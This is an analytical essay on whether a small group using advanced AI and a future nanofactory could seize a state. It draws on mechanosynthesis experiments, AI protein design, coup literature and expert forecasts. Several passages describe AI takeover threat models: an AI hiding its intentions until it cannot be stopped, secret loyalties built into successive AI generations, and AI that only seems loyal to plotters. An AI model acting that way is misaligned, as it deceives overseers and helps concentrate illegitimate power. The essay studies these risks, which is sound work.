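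The table also covers only the progress CBN has made so far, and most of the work toward a nanofactory remains. Better tools might speed up the later stages, as they did in the genome project. Even so, to produce a complete nanofactory from scratch in two or three years, AI would have to do much more than eliminate the time that a project like CBN's spends on thinking.

### Proteins designed by AI

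AI has made the most progress with proteins, which are the starting point of Yudkowsky's route. When he first described it, critics asked how even a superintelligence could predict a protein's folded shape. He said in 2022 that he heard this objection less often after AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts many protein shapes well.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) reports that its general-purpose models can design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), gives the laboratory results. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to bind to five targets, then specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9 per cent) bound, including at least one for each target. The paper that introduced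 RFdiffusion, a specialised protein-design model, had reported a success rate of 19 per cent.

Redesigning antibodies that already worked proved easier. In a second round, the model rewrote the binding loops of six nanobodies (small antibodies), and 128 of the 182 new sequences bound. When it redesigned fragments from five medical antibodies, 179 of the 272 new versions still bound.

These results are impressive for a general-purpose model, but they are also good evidence against the idea that a group could build a protein machine without tests. If a first-stage machine needed ten new proteins, and each design had the same 10.9 per cent chance of working, the chance that the first design would work for every protein is about one in four billion. If the group tested 40 designs for each protein, it would have about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one working design for each of the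 ten. That takes 400 tests, not many more than OpenAI's first round. Laboratory feedback would help far more here than any likely improvement in the designs, and it would be fairly cheap because one laboratory can test hundreds of proteins at once.

The comparison makes the protein route look better than it is, because binding is one of the simplest things a protein can do. A machine part also has to move, fit together with the other parts and control a reaction. Each of these needs its own test, and some faults would appear only once the whole machine was assembled. The protein route therefore offers fast feedback in the early work on single proteins, but less of it during the later move from proteins to stiff tools.

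Automation could speed up feedback in either route, but feedback is still far slower than in software. Quinn (2026) points out in *sensor-actuator bandwidth is an undertheorized crux about takeoff dynamics* that a programmer compiling code gets detailed error messages in milliseconds, whereas ordering a protein from a laboratory takes far longer. Moriarty has suggested that machine learning could sort microscope images, improve the tips and position single atoms. Oak Ridge's system already does some of this but still needs a person when the tip fails.

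Yudkowsky makes a related point in *AGI ruin*, in an argument about how to train safe AI. He says that a million failed training runs at building nanotechnology would not be feasible, so an AI would have to apply skills it had learned elsewhere. If that is right, AI would need a general understanding of chemistry good enough to succeed at mechanosynthesis after relatively few attempts, because it could not learn by trial and error on the scale it did with Go.

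### What a small group could buy

A wealthy group could buy much of what it needs. Commercial firms sell vacuum chambers, cooling equipment, microscopes and silicon wafers, and others make proteins and unusual molecules to order. Money would not be a great obstacle either, since C$220 million is a small sum for a leading AI company and many individuals could afford it.

The group could not buy the intermediate machines, because they do not exist. CBN had to design its own microscope and tool molecules, and a group that copied both could put carbon atoms on a cold chip. Protein suppliers can deliver exactly what a customer orders, but nobody yet knows which proteins would assemble into a nanofactory. Each wrong guess would require another order, delivery and round of tests.

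The group would also need people. CBN had 60 authors, far fewer than the thousands who work in arms production, so with AI and money the group could probably keep its research staff quite small. The staff would still be larger than a handful of conspirators, at least until robots could do delicate laboratory work. Most of them would not have to know what their employer wanted. CBN's declared purpose was better protection against forgery, along with medical and computing uses, and a specialist could join such a project without reason for alarm.

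The research might not attract much attention. titotal thought that people who tried to build such machines would have a good chance of being caught if somebody looked. But a government press release mentioned CBN's programme in 2019, and four years later a physicist who searched the literature and consulted Moriarty found almost no mention of the subject after 2013. CBN was not plotting anything, and a government with access to purchase records and patents would find more than a blogger, but a laboratory of this size is still much easier to overlook than a private army.

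Time is therefore the main obstacle to a small group. titotal argued that an AI relying on people in a laboratory has to work at their pace, while an AI working without them would first need an automated laboratory, which would itself take people and probably years to build. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, countered that people could do the physical work for the AI without slowing it to the speed of human research, and that an automated laboratory might take less than a year to build, or at most a few years.

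Kokotajlo assumed in his estimate a million superintelligences with "an obedient human nation of servants". He may well be right about what they could do, but a group that already commanded an obedient nation would have an industrial base and would not need a nanofactory to seize power.

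## How a working nanofactory could give a small group power over a state

Suppose a dozen people get a working nanofactory, with AI doing most of the research and without a nation that obeys them. They would still have to stay hidden and ahead of their rivals while they made weapons, then use the weapons to take over a country and keep control of it. The last two premises of the argument about small groups are that they could do this, and both concern politics more than chemistry.

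### From powerful states to small groups

Early writers who worried about who would control molecular manufacturing mostly had governments in mind. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler argued that states have always needed people because their power is based on human labour. In his view, a ruler with assemblers and AI would no longer need workers and could get rid of anyone in the way. Drexler also thought the technology would suit a tyrant better than nuclear weapons do, because small machines and AI could help to infiltrate and govern a place, while a bomb can only destroy it. He concluded that it would be too dangerous to let an oppressive state take the lead.

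Drexler thus accepted the sceptic's point that rulers depend on workers but expected technology to end that dependence, though the rulers he described already controlled a state.

Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997) considers competition between states. If military factories can copy themselves, a country one doubling behind has about half its rival's force, so every country would feel pressure to start building first, and later to strike first. The Foresight Institute's *Policy and Prospects* imagines a similar race, in which Japan leads, Europe and the United States chase it, and all sides run both public and secret military programmes. Small groups hardly feature in either account, and Gubrud wrote that it would be "foolish" to expect a small team to develop the technology in the near term.

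Bill Joy's warnings in 2000 were about individuals. *Nanotechnology and Mass Destruction* (Howard, 2002), an article calling for an arms-control treaty, opens with his fear of a "surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals". Joy was comparing their power with that of weapons of mass destruction, so he was thinking more about people destroying a society than running one.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) added secrecy, describing an AI that prepares covertly, hiding its intentions so that nobody shuts it down, and acts openly only when it is too strong to stop. In one example, it spreads tiny factories thinly around the world, and they all begin making weapons at a preset time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What's an example of how ASI takeover could occur?* likewise says that an AI would avoid causing any concern until it was confident that a first strike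 would succeed.

If the AI takes orders from a few people, Bostrom's scenario becomes the modern argument that a small group could seize power. Unlike Bostrom's AI, though, human plotters have to trust one another and want a country to rule afterwards. His scenario also assumes that the AI starts with a great advantage. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, Bostrom says an AI has a "superpower" only if it far exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of the world. A small group would have to gain such an advantage and then protect it.

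### Getting there first

Gubrud doubted that even a superpower would get far ahead. Many countries do the underlying research, and he expected the cost of a crash programme to rise steeply the earlier a country wanted to finish. A country that spent much less might therefore finish only a little later. He thought a country that did get ahead would have at most a few years before others caught up, and that several countries were more likely to succeed at about the same time.

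AI could lengthen a group's lead over its rivals. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* that once AI systems do AI research better than people, the leading company could pull far ahead of the others. Its executives could keep the best systems for themselves and have millions of copies work on whatever they chose. A few months' lead in AI might then give them the equivalent of years of research on nanofactories. But the group would also need to keep up in laboratory experiments, and a rival with slightly worse AI and a hundred times as many microscopes might still build a nanofactory first.

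Even if a group developed a nanofactory first, a state with more electricity could overtake its production. With a 20-megawatt connection, the group would need about ten weeks to go from its first kilogram to a thousand tonnes, whereas a state running the same design on 600 megawatts would need three. The state could therefore get its first kilogram seven weeks after the group and still reach a thousand tonnes at the same time. From then on, it could add about thirty times as much each day.

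Gubrud's rule about missed doublings therefore applies only while both sides have enough energy to keep doubling. At the doubling time of 10,000 seconds in *Nanosystems*, a rival one day behind would have about one four-hundredth of the group's manufacturing capacity. But to keep growing at that speed, the group would need several gigawatts, and it could not draw that much without attracting attention, so it probably could not make full use of its head start and stay hidden.

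Leaks would shorten the head start too. Even a technician who knows nothing of the coup could sell the method. Suppose each person on a project has a 1 per cent chance each year of passing the method to a rival. With 60 people, the number who signed CBN's paper on its microscope, the chance of keeping the method secret for three years is about 16 per cent (0.99^180). With five people it is 86 per cent. The 1 per cent figure is invented, but the example shows why replacing researchers with AI would help with secrecy as well as speed.

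Theft would hurt the group more than it hurts most arms makers because a stolen nanofactory, unlike a stolen missile, could copy itself. A thief who took one kilogram of nanofactory could have a thousand tonnes after twenty doublings. The owners could build in locks, but a state would have its own AI to help break them. The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for just four years, and Soviet spies helped end that monopoly even though an atomic bomb cannot copy itself.

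*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), a paper on the problems that very fast technological progress would bring, lists ways a country or company could make a temporary lead permanent. The leader could buy up scarce minerals and land for power stations, file patents on a huge scale or shape regulation in its favour. These methods suit a large company with lawyers, but they are slow and public, so conspirators could hardly use them.

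The group needs to keep its lead over rivals only until it controls a government. It can then use that government's power stations, police and army to defend the lead. A permanent monopoly looks implausible, but a lead of several months is much easier to imagine, especially if other laboratories have not taken the subject seriously.

### Staying hidden

The laboratory and the factory need not look suspicious, and the finished weapons might also be easy to hide. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that billions of insect-sized drones would fit inside one large aircraft hangar, so someone might be able to build them quickly and secretly.

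Testing would be harder to conceal. Gubrud complained that military planners imagine their future weapons working perfectly against an enemy who behaves as expected and never attacks their weakest point. A small group would be especially prone to this mistake because it could not hold exercises or learn from earlier wars. Simulation would help, but a weapon that works in a hangar may fail in rain, in a crowded street or when someone jams its radio. The group's weakest point would be its few members, whom the police could quickly arrest.

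The group's use of AI might also expose it. A system able to design a nanofactory would probably run, at least at first, in a few large data centres, whose owners could check what customers asked it to do. An outsider could steal the model or wait for someone to release an equally capable one, but by then rivals might have it too. The people best placed to use it in secret are those who run the AI company or oversee it for the government. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar likewise expect the main danger to come from leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials. Such people already have an institution behind them, so the scenario of a group with only a nanofactory is less realistic.

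A government could look for signs of such a plot. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that AI surveillance could help to find people planning a coup, just as it could help a dictator find dissidents. Gubrud thought that countries could reassure one another by letting foreign monitors check that nobody was building weapons on a vast scale. That would work much better against an arms race between states than against a coup, because a thousand tonnes is tiny by the standards of a national army. Inspectors would need to see inside ordinary factories and know what a nanofactory looked like. An essay published by Nanotechnology Now urged the United States to start organising international regulation before the technology arrived, partly because nobody knows when that will be.

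### How much force would be enough

A thousand tonnes of weapons is a small arsenal by weight. Fifty modern tanks weigh about three times as much, and an American aircraft carrier about a hundred times as much. Whether a thousand tonnes would be enough depends on what the group is trying to do.

A coup in the group's own country requires the least force. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar note that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Soldiers often decide a coup by staying in barracks, usually because they think the plotters have already won or because they do not want to shoot at their countrymen. A group with a million small drones could threaten the people who give orders and cut off units that might resist, without defeating the whole army. It would still have to persuade the rest of the army that resistance was pointless,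 which might be hard for a previously unknown faction.

Nuclear weapons would do little to stop such a coup, since a government cannot use them against plotters in its own capital. But the plotters would have to win over the officers who control the arsenal, or at least prevent them from acting. If the plotters succeeded, the arsenal would protect them from foreign governments that wanted to restore the old regime.

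Defeating another nuclear-armed state would be much harder. Gubrud expected nuclear weapons to deter attack until nanotechnology was very advanced, and he doubted that politicians would risk attacking a large arsenal even then. He described three things that might eventually weaken nuclear deterrence: deep shelters for the whole population, very large numbers of small interceptors, and tiny devices that entered an enemy's bases and disabled the weapons there. A small group could not dig shelters for millions of people in secret. Interceptors and sabotage would have to work almost perfectly, because a few surviving warheads could destroy the attacker's cities. The defender could also build more warheads, hide them better, or use radiation against the small machines, which Gubrud thought would be particularly vulnerable to it.

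In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether an economy twice the size of a rival's could be worth 30 years of technological lead, enough for military dominance. A nanofactory might give its owners a similar lead in the quality of their weapons, which is the best reason to think that a thousand tonnes of its products could have more military effect than their weight suggests. Better weapons helped the coalition win the Gulf War of 1991, but Gubrud warned against drawing lessons from it because Iraq was also outnumbered and had no allies.

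A small group could therefore plausibly take over the state it lives in, but defeating a foreign nuclear power is much less plausible. A group that held a leading country, however, could use that country's resources against others. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think that a coup in the country with the most advanced AI could eventually lead to control over the rest of the world.

### Destroying a state and governing one

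Much of the writing on nanotechnology as a weapon is about destruction. Ruling people takes far more than killing them, which requires only a weapon that works once. A ruler has to find out who is disobeying, make threats that people believe, keep food and water coming, and do all this every day for years. Gubrud makes a similar point about war when he writes that killing is easy but killing "with impunity" is hard if the enemy is numerous and well armed.

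Once a coup has succeeded, a nanofactory would matter less than AI that could run machines, watch the population and do the work of officials. The nanofactory could produce cameras, robots and vehicles in large numbers, but without such AI the ruler would still need thousands of loyal people. A ruler who had the AI but no nanofactory could use the ordinary factories that a captured state already has.

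A nanofactory would make a group that had seized power harder to remove. A general strike works because a government needs what the strikers produce. Rulers who could make most goods from propane and electricity would need much less from them, as long as the gas wells and power stations kept running. Foreign sanctions would be less effective for the same reason. IEET's *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology* predicts that countries that can make everything for themselves will have less reason to stay on good terms with others. Oil states already have some of this independence, since a government that lives on oil revenue has less need to bargain with taxpayers. Their rulers still depend on soldiers and police, though, and sometimes lose power to them.

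The new rulers would depend on their AI in a similar way. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn that people might carry out a coup with AI systems that only seemed loyal and later took power for themselves. This danger is especially great with a nanofactory, because the AI would have designed machines with billions of parts, and none of the plotters could check them the way a general can inspect a tank.

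### Two routes that need less new technology

Davidson distinguishes three kinds of AI-enabled coup in an interview with Wiblin (2025), *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*. Plotters might turn an existing military against its government, a private group might build its own AI-controlled forces, or an elected leader might use AI to dismantle the checks on executive power. A private group could build its forces with a nanofactory or with robot factories.

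*AI-Enabled Coups* gives most of its attention to institutions that already exist. Its authors identify three things that would make a coup easier.

1. **Open loyalty.** A head of state gets the army or civil service to replace people with AI systems that follow the leader's orders, even illegal ones. Soldiers have often refused to take part in coups, and these systems would not refuse.
2. **Secret loyalty.** A company's chief executive has its AI systems build hidden loyalty into the next generation, which passes it on to the one after. Eventually the army buys a system that passes its security tests and later obeys the executive.
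3. **Exclusive access.** A few people keep the best AI for themselves and use it to plan strategy, design weapons or break into other people's computers.

AI systems that are openly or secretly loyal to the plotters are useful for a coup only after governments and armies have put AI in charge of important work. Exclusive access to AI could work sooner, but one of its main uses would be hacking robots the army already had. In each case the state has paid for the weapons, and the plotters need only control them. Researchers have already trained AI systems to hide their aims, although Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe the present versions as basic and easy to discover.

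Robot factories would give a group weapons of its own, but the group would need land, a lot of time and a government that let it continue. In its research note on the industrial explosion, Forethought estimates that the most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. Even after engineers had perfected a humanoid robot, making millions of them would take years. A company might build them openly and sell them to everyone, and the government might welcome the investment until it was too late to object, although it would have plenty of time to change its mind before then.

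| | Taking over existing forces | Building robot factories | Building a nanofactory |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the group needs first | High office, control of the AI that an army uses, or the means to hack it | A rich company, land and a tolerant government | Very capable AI and a laboratory |
| Who supplies the weapons | The state | The group's own visible factories | One or more inconspicuous sites |
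| Time to build up force | None, once the army has automated | Years | Weeks, after years of research |
| Who might stop it | Auditors, courts, legislators and loyal officers | Any government that objects to the factories | Rivals, or police who find the site |
| What nobody has yet shown | AI that could reliably run an army | Robots that can do all factory work | Most of the chemistry and all of the factory |

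MacAskill and Moorhouse list atomically precise manufacturing (APM) among highly destructive technologies, beside new bioweapons, drone swarms and larger nuclear arsenals. They expect it to be mainly useful for building things, but note that it could also make the other weapons on the list. APM is not in their separate list of ways to concentrate power, which includes loyal automated armies, military coups, economic inequality and the advantages of moving first.

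MacAskill and Moorhouse come close to the argument about small groups when they write that a non-state actor could build an automated army from scratch, and that a company at the technological frontier could do so very quickly. But they attribute the speed to the growth of robot factories, not to atomically precise manufacturing (APM). They do not connect APM to private armies, and their account of how such an army might arise does not need it. Readers could easily make the connection, since a machine that can make drone swarms can make an army.

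### Why an unlikely route gets so much attention

The nanofactory matters to this debate even if it is the least likely route. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a small group has a 5 per cent chance of seizing a major state over some period by taking over existing forces, a 1 per cent chance by building robot factories and a 0.5 per cent chance by building a nanofactory. If only one of these can happen, the total chance is 6.5 per cent, and the nanofactory accounts for about 8 per cent of it. Someone who wanted to prevent coups in general would put most of their effort into the army's AI.

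If the group has no industrial base of its own and cannot turn the forces of an existing army or government to its own use, the other two routes are closed, and the nanofactory accounts for nearly all of the remaining risk. A sceptic who says that a small group could never take power without an industrial base is making a claim about exactly these cases. An advocate can show that the claim is too strong by finding one route that might work, however improbable. Molecular manufacturing therefore comes up often in arguments about whether such a takeover is possible, but much less in discussions of what is most likely to happen.

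The nanofactory's share of the total risk would also grow if governments reduced the other risks. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that armies buy AI from several independent suppliers, that outsiders audit it for secret loyalties and that no single person command enough of it to stage a coup. If safeguards like these, together with controls on robot factories, cut the two larger risks by nine-tenths, the total would fall to 1.1 per cent, and the nanofactory would make up almost half of it. Rules about military purchasing would not stop a private laboratory, but rules on sharing the best AI widely might help, because they would make it harder for one group to get ahead.

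### The objection that six premises are too many

The most common objection to the scenario is that it depends on too many premises. If each of the six were independent and had a 50 per cent chance of being true, the chance of all six being true would be only 1.6 per cent (0.5^6). Fifty per cent seems too high for some of them, so the true figure might be far lower.

The premises are not independent, though, because several of them depend on how capable AI becomes. Suppose there is an even chance that AI turns out to be extremely capable. If it does, each premise has an 80 per cent chance, and if it does not, each has a 20 per cent chance. Each premise still has a 50 per cent chance overall, but the chance of all six is now:

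0.5 × 0.8^6 + 0.5 × 0.2^6 ≈ 13 per cent

This is eight times the earlier figure, but it exaggerates the effect, because no AI can change which reactions work or how much heat a machine gives off. If only three of the premises depend on AI in this way and the other three are independent, with a 50 per cent chance each, the chance that all six are true is about 3 per cent. The premise about being first might become less likely as AI improves, because rivals and police would have better AI too.

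The adjustment also depends on how someone arrived at the figures. If they judged each premise assuming the earlier ones were true, they have already allowed for the connection, and 1.6 per cent is correct. If they judged each one separately and then multiplied, the answer is probably too low.

Advocates can add that almost any prediction looks unlikely once it is divided into enough steps. For plotters to use an army's AI in a coup, AI has to become good enough to run an army, the army has to adopt it, the plotters have to gain control of it, nobody must notice, and the other forces have to stand aside. If each of these five steps has a 50 per cent chance, the chance of all five happening is about 3 per cent. Advocates are right that a scenario split into six steps should not be compared with one left whole. But this does not make the two scenarios equally likely, because the nanofactory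 scenario also needs a working technology that nobody has come close to building.

### The objection that easier routes come first

The other main objection is that nobody who could build a nanofactory would need one to seize power. An AI that can solve the hardest problems in chemistry could probably also hack an army's robots, win an election or run a company that buys what it needs. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that people could use AI of intermediate ability to seize a country before anyone has superintelligence. If so, the coup would happen before the nanofactory was ready. Gubrud wrote in 1997 that advanced AI could lead to much the same military dangers even if assemblers proved unworkable.

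Advocates can reply that the easier routes are not open to everyone. Plotters cannot hack an army that has kept people in charge of its weapons, and they cannot build robot factories where the government forbids it. A state that closed both routes might still have no law covering a laboratory that works on carbon and silicon. A nanofactory might also appeal to plotters who did not want to rely on soldiers or officials who could later turn against them.

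This reply works only in fairly narrow circumstances. The state has to protect its army and its industry but leave a few people alone with the world's best AI for the months or years the research would take. That could happen, particularly if those people were senior figures in an AI company and the government trusted them. But a government that worried about coups would already have good reason to watch them, because exclusive access to the best AI makes all the other routes to power easier too.

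## How credible experts find the scenario

Most of the expert opinion on record about the nanofactory scenario concerns whether molecular manufacturing is possible or when it might arrive. Possibility is mainly a question for physicists and chemists. Timing also depends on money and AI, and whether the technology would let a small group take power depends largely on politics. Citing an expert for or against the scenario therefore requires checking which of these questions the expert was answering.

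### Whether it is possible

The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering, Britain's national academies of science and engineering, gave the harshest official verdict in a 2004 joint report on nanotechnology. GiveWell reproduces the report's two short passages on the subject. In the main text, the academies wrote that they had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible, and no interest in developing them from mainstream scientists or industry. In an annex, they added that most scientists believed a mechanical self-replicating nano-robot was impossible, but they concluded more mildly that making one was "well beyond the current state of knowledge".

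The annex gives weak reasons for thinking that the machine is impossible, and not just far beyond present knowledge. It relies mainly on Smalley's two finger objections, which CBN's tools have since overcome on silicon. It also cites the Harvard chemist George Whitesides, who doubted that an assembler could handle the energy it would absorb and release, and it warns that atoms in the surrounding gas or liquid would knock the device about. An arm in a vacuum would avoid most of that bombardment, but a nanofactory would still have Whitesides's problem because it has to get rid of so much heat. GiveWell noted that the academies were discussing the old free-moving assembler, so it was unclear how much of their criticism applied to a factory.

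The US National Research Council was more careful in its 2006 review for Congress, which declined to rely on Drexler's calculations. Its committee wrote that many scientists foresee a distant future in which people can build nearly any stable chemical structure from atoms or molecules. But it found Drexler's proposals hard to evaluate because so few experiments had tested the ideas behind them. It placed his work outside the mainstream of both science and engineering, and compared it to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space rockets and to modern studies of space elevators. The comparison is fair and leaves the outcome open, because the first satellite reached orbit 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's paper, while nobody has built a space elevator.

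The committee recommended funding researchers who could produce experiments linked to the theoretical models. Drexler later told GiveWell that leaders of the nanotechnology community in Washington had first tried to prevent the study and then pressed for a negative conclusion, and that the funding recommendation disappeared from the executive summary. This is only his account, but if accurate, it would help explain why so little money followed.

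GiveWell's review is the best record of what individual experts thought. Nick Beckstead prepared it from conversations in 2014 and 2015, and the same text appears on the site of Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell. Beckstead consulted five people: Drexler, Phoenix, Jones, Moriarty and Adam Marblestone, an MIT scientist who advised Open Philanthropy. He disclosed that he had worked with Drexler at Oxford and that the review relied heavily on Drexler's perspective because Drexler had done so much of the work on the subject.

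The five generally found it plausible that some form of atomically precise manufacturing was possible in principle. Marblestone thought it appeared compatible with known physics and that nobody had disproved the basic idea, although many of Drexler's details might be wrong. Jones again pointed to living cells, but doubted that artificial machines would outperform organisms at their own tasks. He could not see how anyone would get from soft machines to hard ones, though he had no technical grounds for ruling it out. Moriarty expected the method to work only with a limited range of materials.

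This agreement is limited, because "some form" could mean anything from an improved ribosome to a desktop factory that makes weapons. GiveWell said it did not know what range of materials, production speed or degree of self-replication its interviewees considered realistic.

Ben Snodin, who has a doctorate in DNA nanotechnology from Oxford and now publishes as Benedict Bruckamp, gave numerical estimates in his 2022 paper *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area*. ("EA" is effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the best ways to do good.) He gave a 50 per cent chance that people could ever build a complex system of stiff molecular machines that works fast in a vacuum and feeds larger assembly machines. If they could, he gave a 10 to 50 per cent chance that such a system could make a wide range of very good products for at most $1,000 a kilogram and produce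 its own weight in three days or less. Multiplying the two gives 5 to 25 per cent overall. For advanced nanotechnology of any kind with similar abilities, including designs that depend less on stiff parts, he guessed 20 to 70 per cent.

Snodin called these numbers very unstable, as their wide ranges show. The lower figure also assumes a stricter standard than a coup requires. He thought high maintenance costs might prevent a working system from making cheap products. But a thousand tonnes at $1,000 a kilogram would cost a billion dollars, and conspirators with access to a leading AI company might be willing to pay several times that.

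### When it might arrive

Drexler has been more cautious about dates than his reputation suggests. In a 1991 book, he and two co-authors wrote that "No one knows" when molecular nanotechnology would arrive (Ventura, 2026, *Engines of Creation at 40*). In 2014 he told GiveWell that it would take a long time if research went on as it was, but that with agreement on how to proceed and enough money, success within ten years would be hard to rule out. Phoenix also thought ten years might be enough for a secret government project that hired competent but not famous scientists.

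The other three expected it to take longer. Marblestone thought it extremely unlikely that molecular manufacturing would cause dangers such as international instability within ten years, and he was right. Moriarty estimated optimistically that researchers might use scanning probes to build small three-dimensional objects atom by atom in about 30 years, around 2044. He thought advanced manufacturing extremely unlikely before then, and said that others who worked with scanning probe microscopes held similar views.

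Jones and Drexler disagreed about why progress had been slow. Drexler blamed the lack of agreement about whether the technology was feasible and how to develop it, whereas Jones mainly blamed the difficulty of the science. Jones estimated that £10 million a year for ten years would probably be enough to bring progress, though he would have spent it on soft machines. CBN's project had roughly that budget for the hard route, and both men could claim some support from its results. The project produced controlled reactions that nobody had achieved before, but after seven years its longest structure was a chain of four carbon atoms.

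Snodin gave the most explicit timing estimates. His median date for advanced nanotechnology, if it is feasible, was 2110. Allowing for the chance that it is not feasible, he gave it a 4 to 5 per cent chance of arriving by 2040. That chance fell to 1 or 2 per cent on the assumption that it arrives before transformative AI, his term for AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

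| Who | Date | Estimate | What it assumes about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler | 2014 | Hard to rule out within ten years of starting a well-funded programme | No mention of AI |
| Moriarty | 2014 | Small 3D objects in about 30 years at best, advanced manufacturing later | No mention of AI |
| Snodin | 2022 | 4 to 5 per cent by 2040 | Transformative AI may come first |
| Snodin | 2022 | 1 to 2 per cent by 2040 | Nanotechnology comes before transformative AI |
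| Cotra | 2026 | Probably within a year or two | A large population of superhuman AI agents already exists |

These estimates conflict less than they seem to. Moriarty was forecasting the work of human scientists, while Cotra's year or two begins only once AI is far better than they are. Anyone who expects such AI before 2030 should probably put the chance of the technology arriving by 2040 well above Snodin's 5 per cent. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, repeats Snodin's estimate in its profile of the subject but adds that automated research might bring the technology much sooner. It also says that AI able to do this would transform the world by itself, so preparing for nanofactories now might prove irrelevant.

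The argument about small groups depends on the chance that AI develops a nanofactory before robots transform industry, and none of the estimates measures that chance. Snodin's lower estimate leaves out most of the help that AI could give, and his higher one includes futures in which automated industry has already spread.

GiveWell did not consider the subject urgent in 2015, largely because it judged that atomically precise manufacturing did not yet pose a significant risk. It was also unsure whether faster progress would be good or bad, and thought policy research might have little effect until more people agreed that the technology was feasible. Drexler, who had more reason than most to want such research, also called a large effort premature. Snodin wanted only slightly more research, with two or three people spending at least half their time on the question within three years.

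Both reviews also assumed there would be time to react. GiveWell's interviewees thought a close observer of the field was extremely unlikely to be surprised by a sudden jump in dangerous abilities, unless somebody ran a secret project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Drexler found such a project implausible in the climate of the time. Marblestone thought outsiders would notice gaps in chemical shipments, funding and researchers' time, and that secrecy would slow the work by cutting it off from lucky discoveries elsewhere, such as DNA origami.

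The history of CBN weakens this assurance somewhat. In 2015 GiveWell wrote that there was no focused research effort towards atomically precise manufacturing, but the secretive company that became CBN had been pursuing one since 2008. Snodin had heard of the project by 2022, but GiveWell, a careful reviewer, had missed it despite speaking to several of the best-informed people in the field.

### What the 2026 experiments changed

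CBN's results are close to what the National Research Council had asked for, since they connect a theoretical proposal to experiment. They are too recent to have influenced any of the reviews or estimates above. Much of the public response has come from people connected to the work.

In a post quoted by Future Timeline (2026), Damian Allis, who had worked on the theory for over 22 years, called it "beyond gratifying" to report experimental advances. According to Wang, Jeremy Barton, who built CBN's experimental programme, described the work as fully validating forty years of theory. His claim is too strong, because CBN has tested only a few of the reactions in that theory and has not made diamond.

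Barton appears to have been more measured elsewhere. In a forum thread that gene-h (2026) started in May, *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Silicon*, a user called jeremybarton wrote that whether this can be done was settled and the next question was how to scale it up. Scaling up would take a great many manipulators, which the user admitted people are "not actually great at building". One suggestion was to start with less effective manipulators made from proteins, DNA and nanoelectronics. Barton has made a similar change in his own career. According to XPRIZE's *Dr. Jeremy Barton*, he spent 15 years on scanning-probe fabrication and now runs an institute that draws on protein engineering and uses electronics to control molecular machines.

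Allis has also been modest about what comes next. A book chapter described on Somewhereville's *Free Astronomy Magazine* page discusses early medical uses of the technology, but only for structures with "no moving parts". The chapter includes a joke that this may annoy both sides of the feasibility debate. A device without moving parts could be a useful sensor or filter, but not a nanofactory.

Investors and enthusiasts have mostly made similar distinctions. Wang, an early investor in the company, estimates that 60 to 70 per cent of the early requirements in a published roadmap have been demonstrated or can be strongly inferred. But these requirements are for a laboratory workstation that performs the basic reactions, not for a factory. The cryonics publication Biostasis also treats the results as supporting only Drexler's chemistry, and lists independent replication as an open question.

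People working on rival approaches have less reason to be generous. *Engineering Wet Programmable Nanosystems* (2026) accepts that experimenters have demonstrated mechanosynthesis in principle, but points out that the machines it was supposed to produce do not exist. The developer who wrote the paper looked for ordinary chemical methods instead because of that gap. In the forum thread, one commenter put practical uses more than a decade away, because making any material in quantity would take billions of building processes running in parallel. Another thought the result might be the humble beginning of mechanosynthesis or "a parlor trick forever". Nobody can check these anonymous commenters' expertise, but the point about billions of processes is plainly right.

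CBN has begun to present its work to physicists who have no stake in it. In June, Thanabalasingam (2026) gave a talk, *Enabling Atomically Precise Fabrication Through Inverted Mode STM*, at the Canadian Association of Physicists' congress. The opinions of these physicists, and of Jones and Moriarty, would be worth more than most of those above.

Moriarty's earlier statements suggest that the results need not change his mind much. In a 2011 interview that GiveWell quotes, he said that single-atom chemistry driven purely by mechanical force was "demonstrably valid", and that Smalley had misunderstood key parts of it. He doubted that the method would extend to large objects or to most materials, and CBN has not tested it on either. A flat pattern of short carbon chains also does not show that his estimate of 30 years for small solid objects was too pessimistic.

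The experiments should therefore change the minds of people who agreed with Smalley that controlled reactions of this kind could not work. They provide little evidence about whether a complete factory is possible. They are also slight evidence for an earlier date, because Snodin expected slow progress partly on the grounds that moving atoms with scanning probes had hardly improved since 1989, which is no longer true. His other reasons still apply, including the enormous engineering work that would follow and the lack of commercial uses for the first few steps.

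### Whether it would give a small group power

The closest thing to an expert poll on the danger is an informal survey from July 2008. Participants at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks gave their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports these median answers, among others.

| Cause of death | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
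|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotech weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| The largest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| The largest nanotech accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |

The survey's participants thought nanotech weapons were as likely as AI to wipe out humanity, and much more dangerous than a grey-goo accident. The survey listed AI as a separate cause of death and gave no instructions on whether to assume that AI would help develop the weapons.

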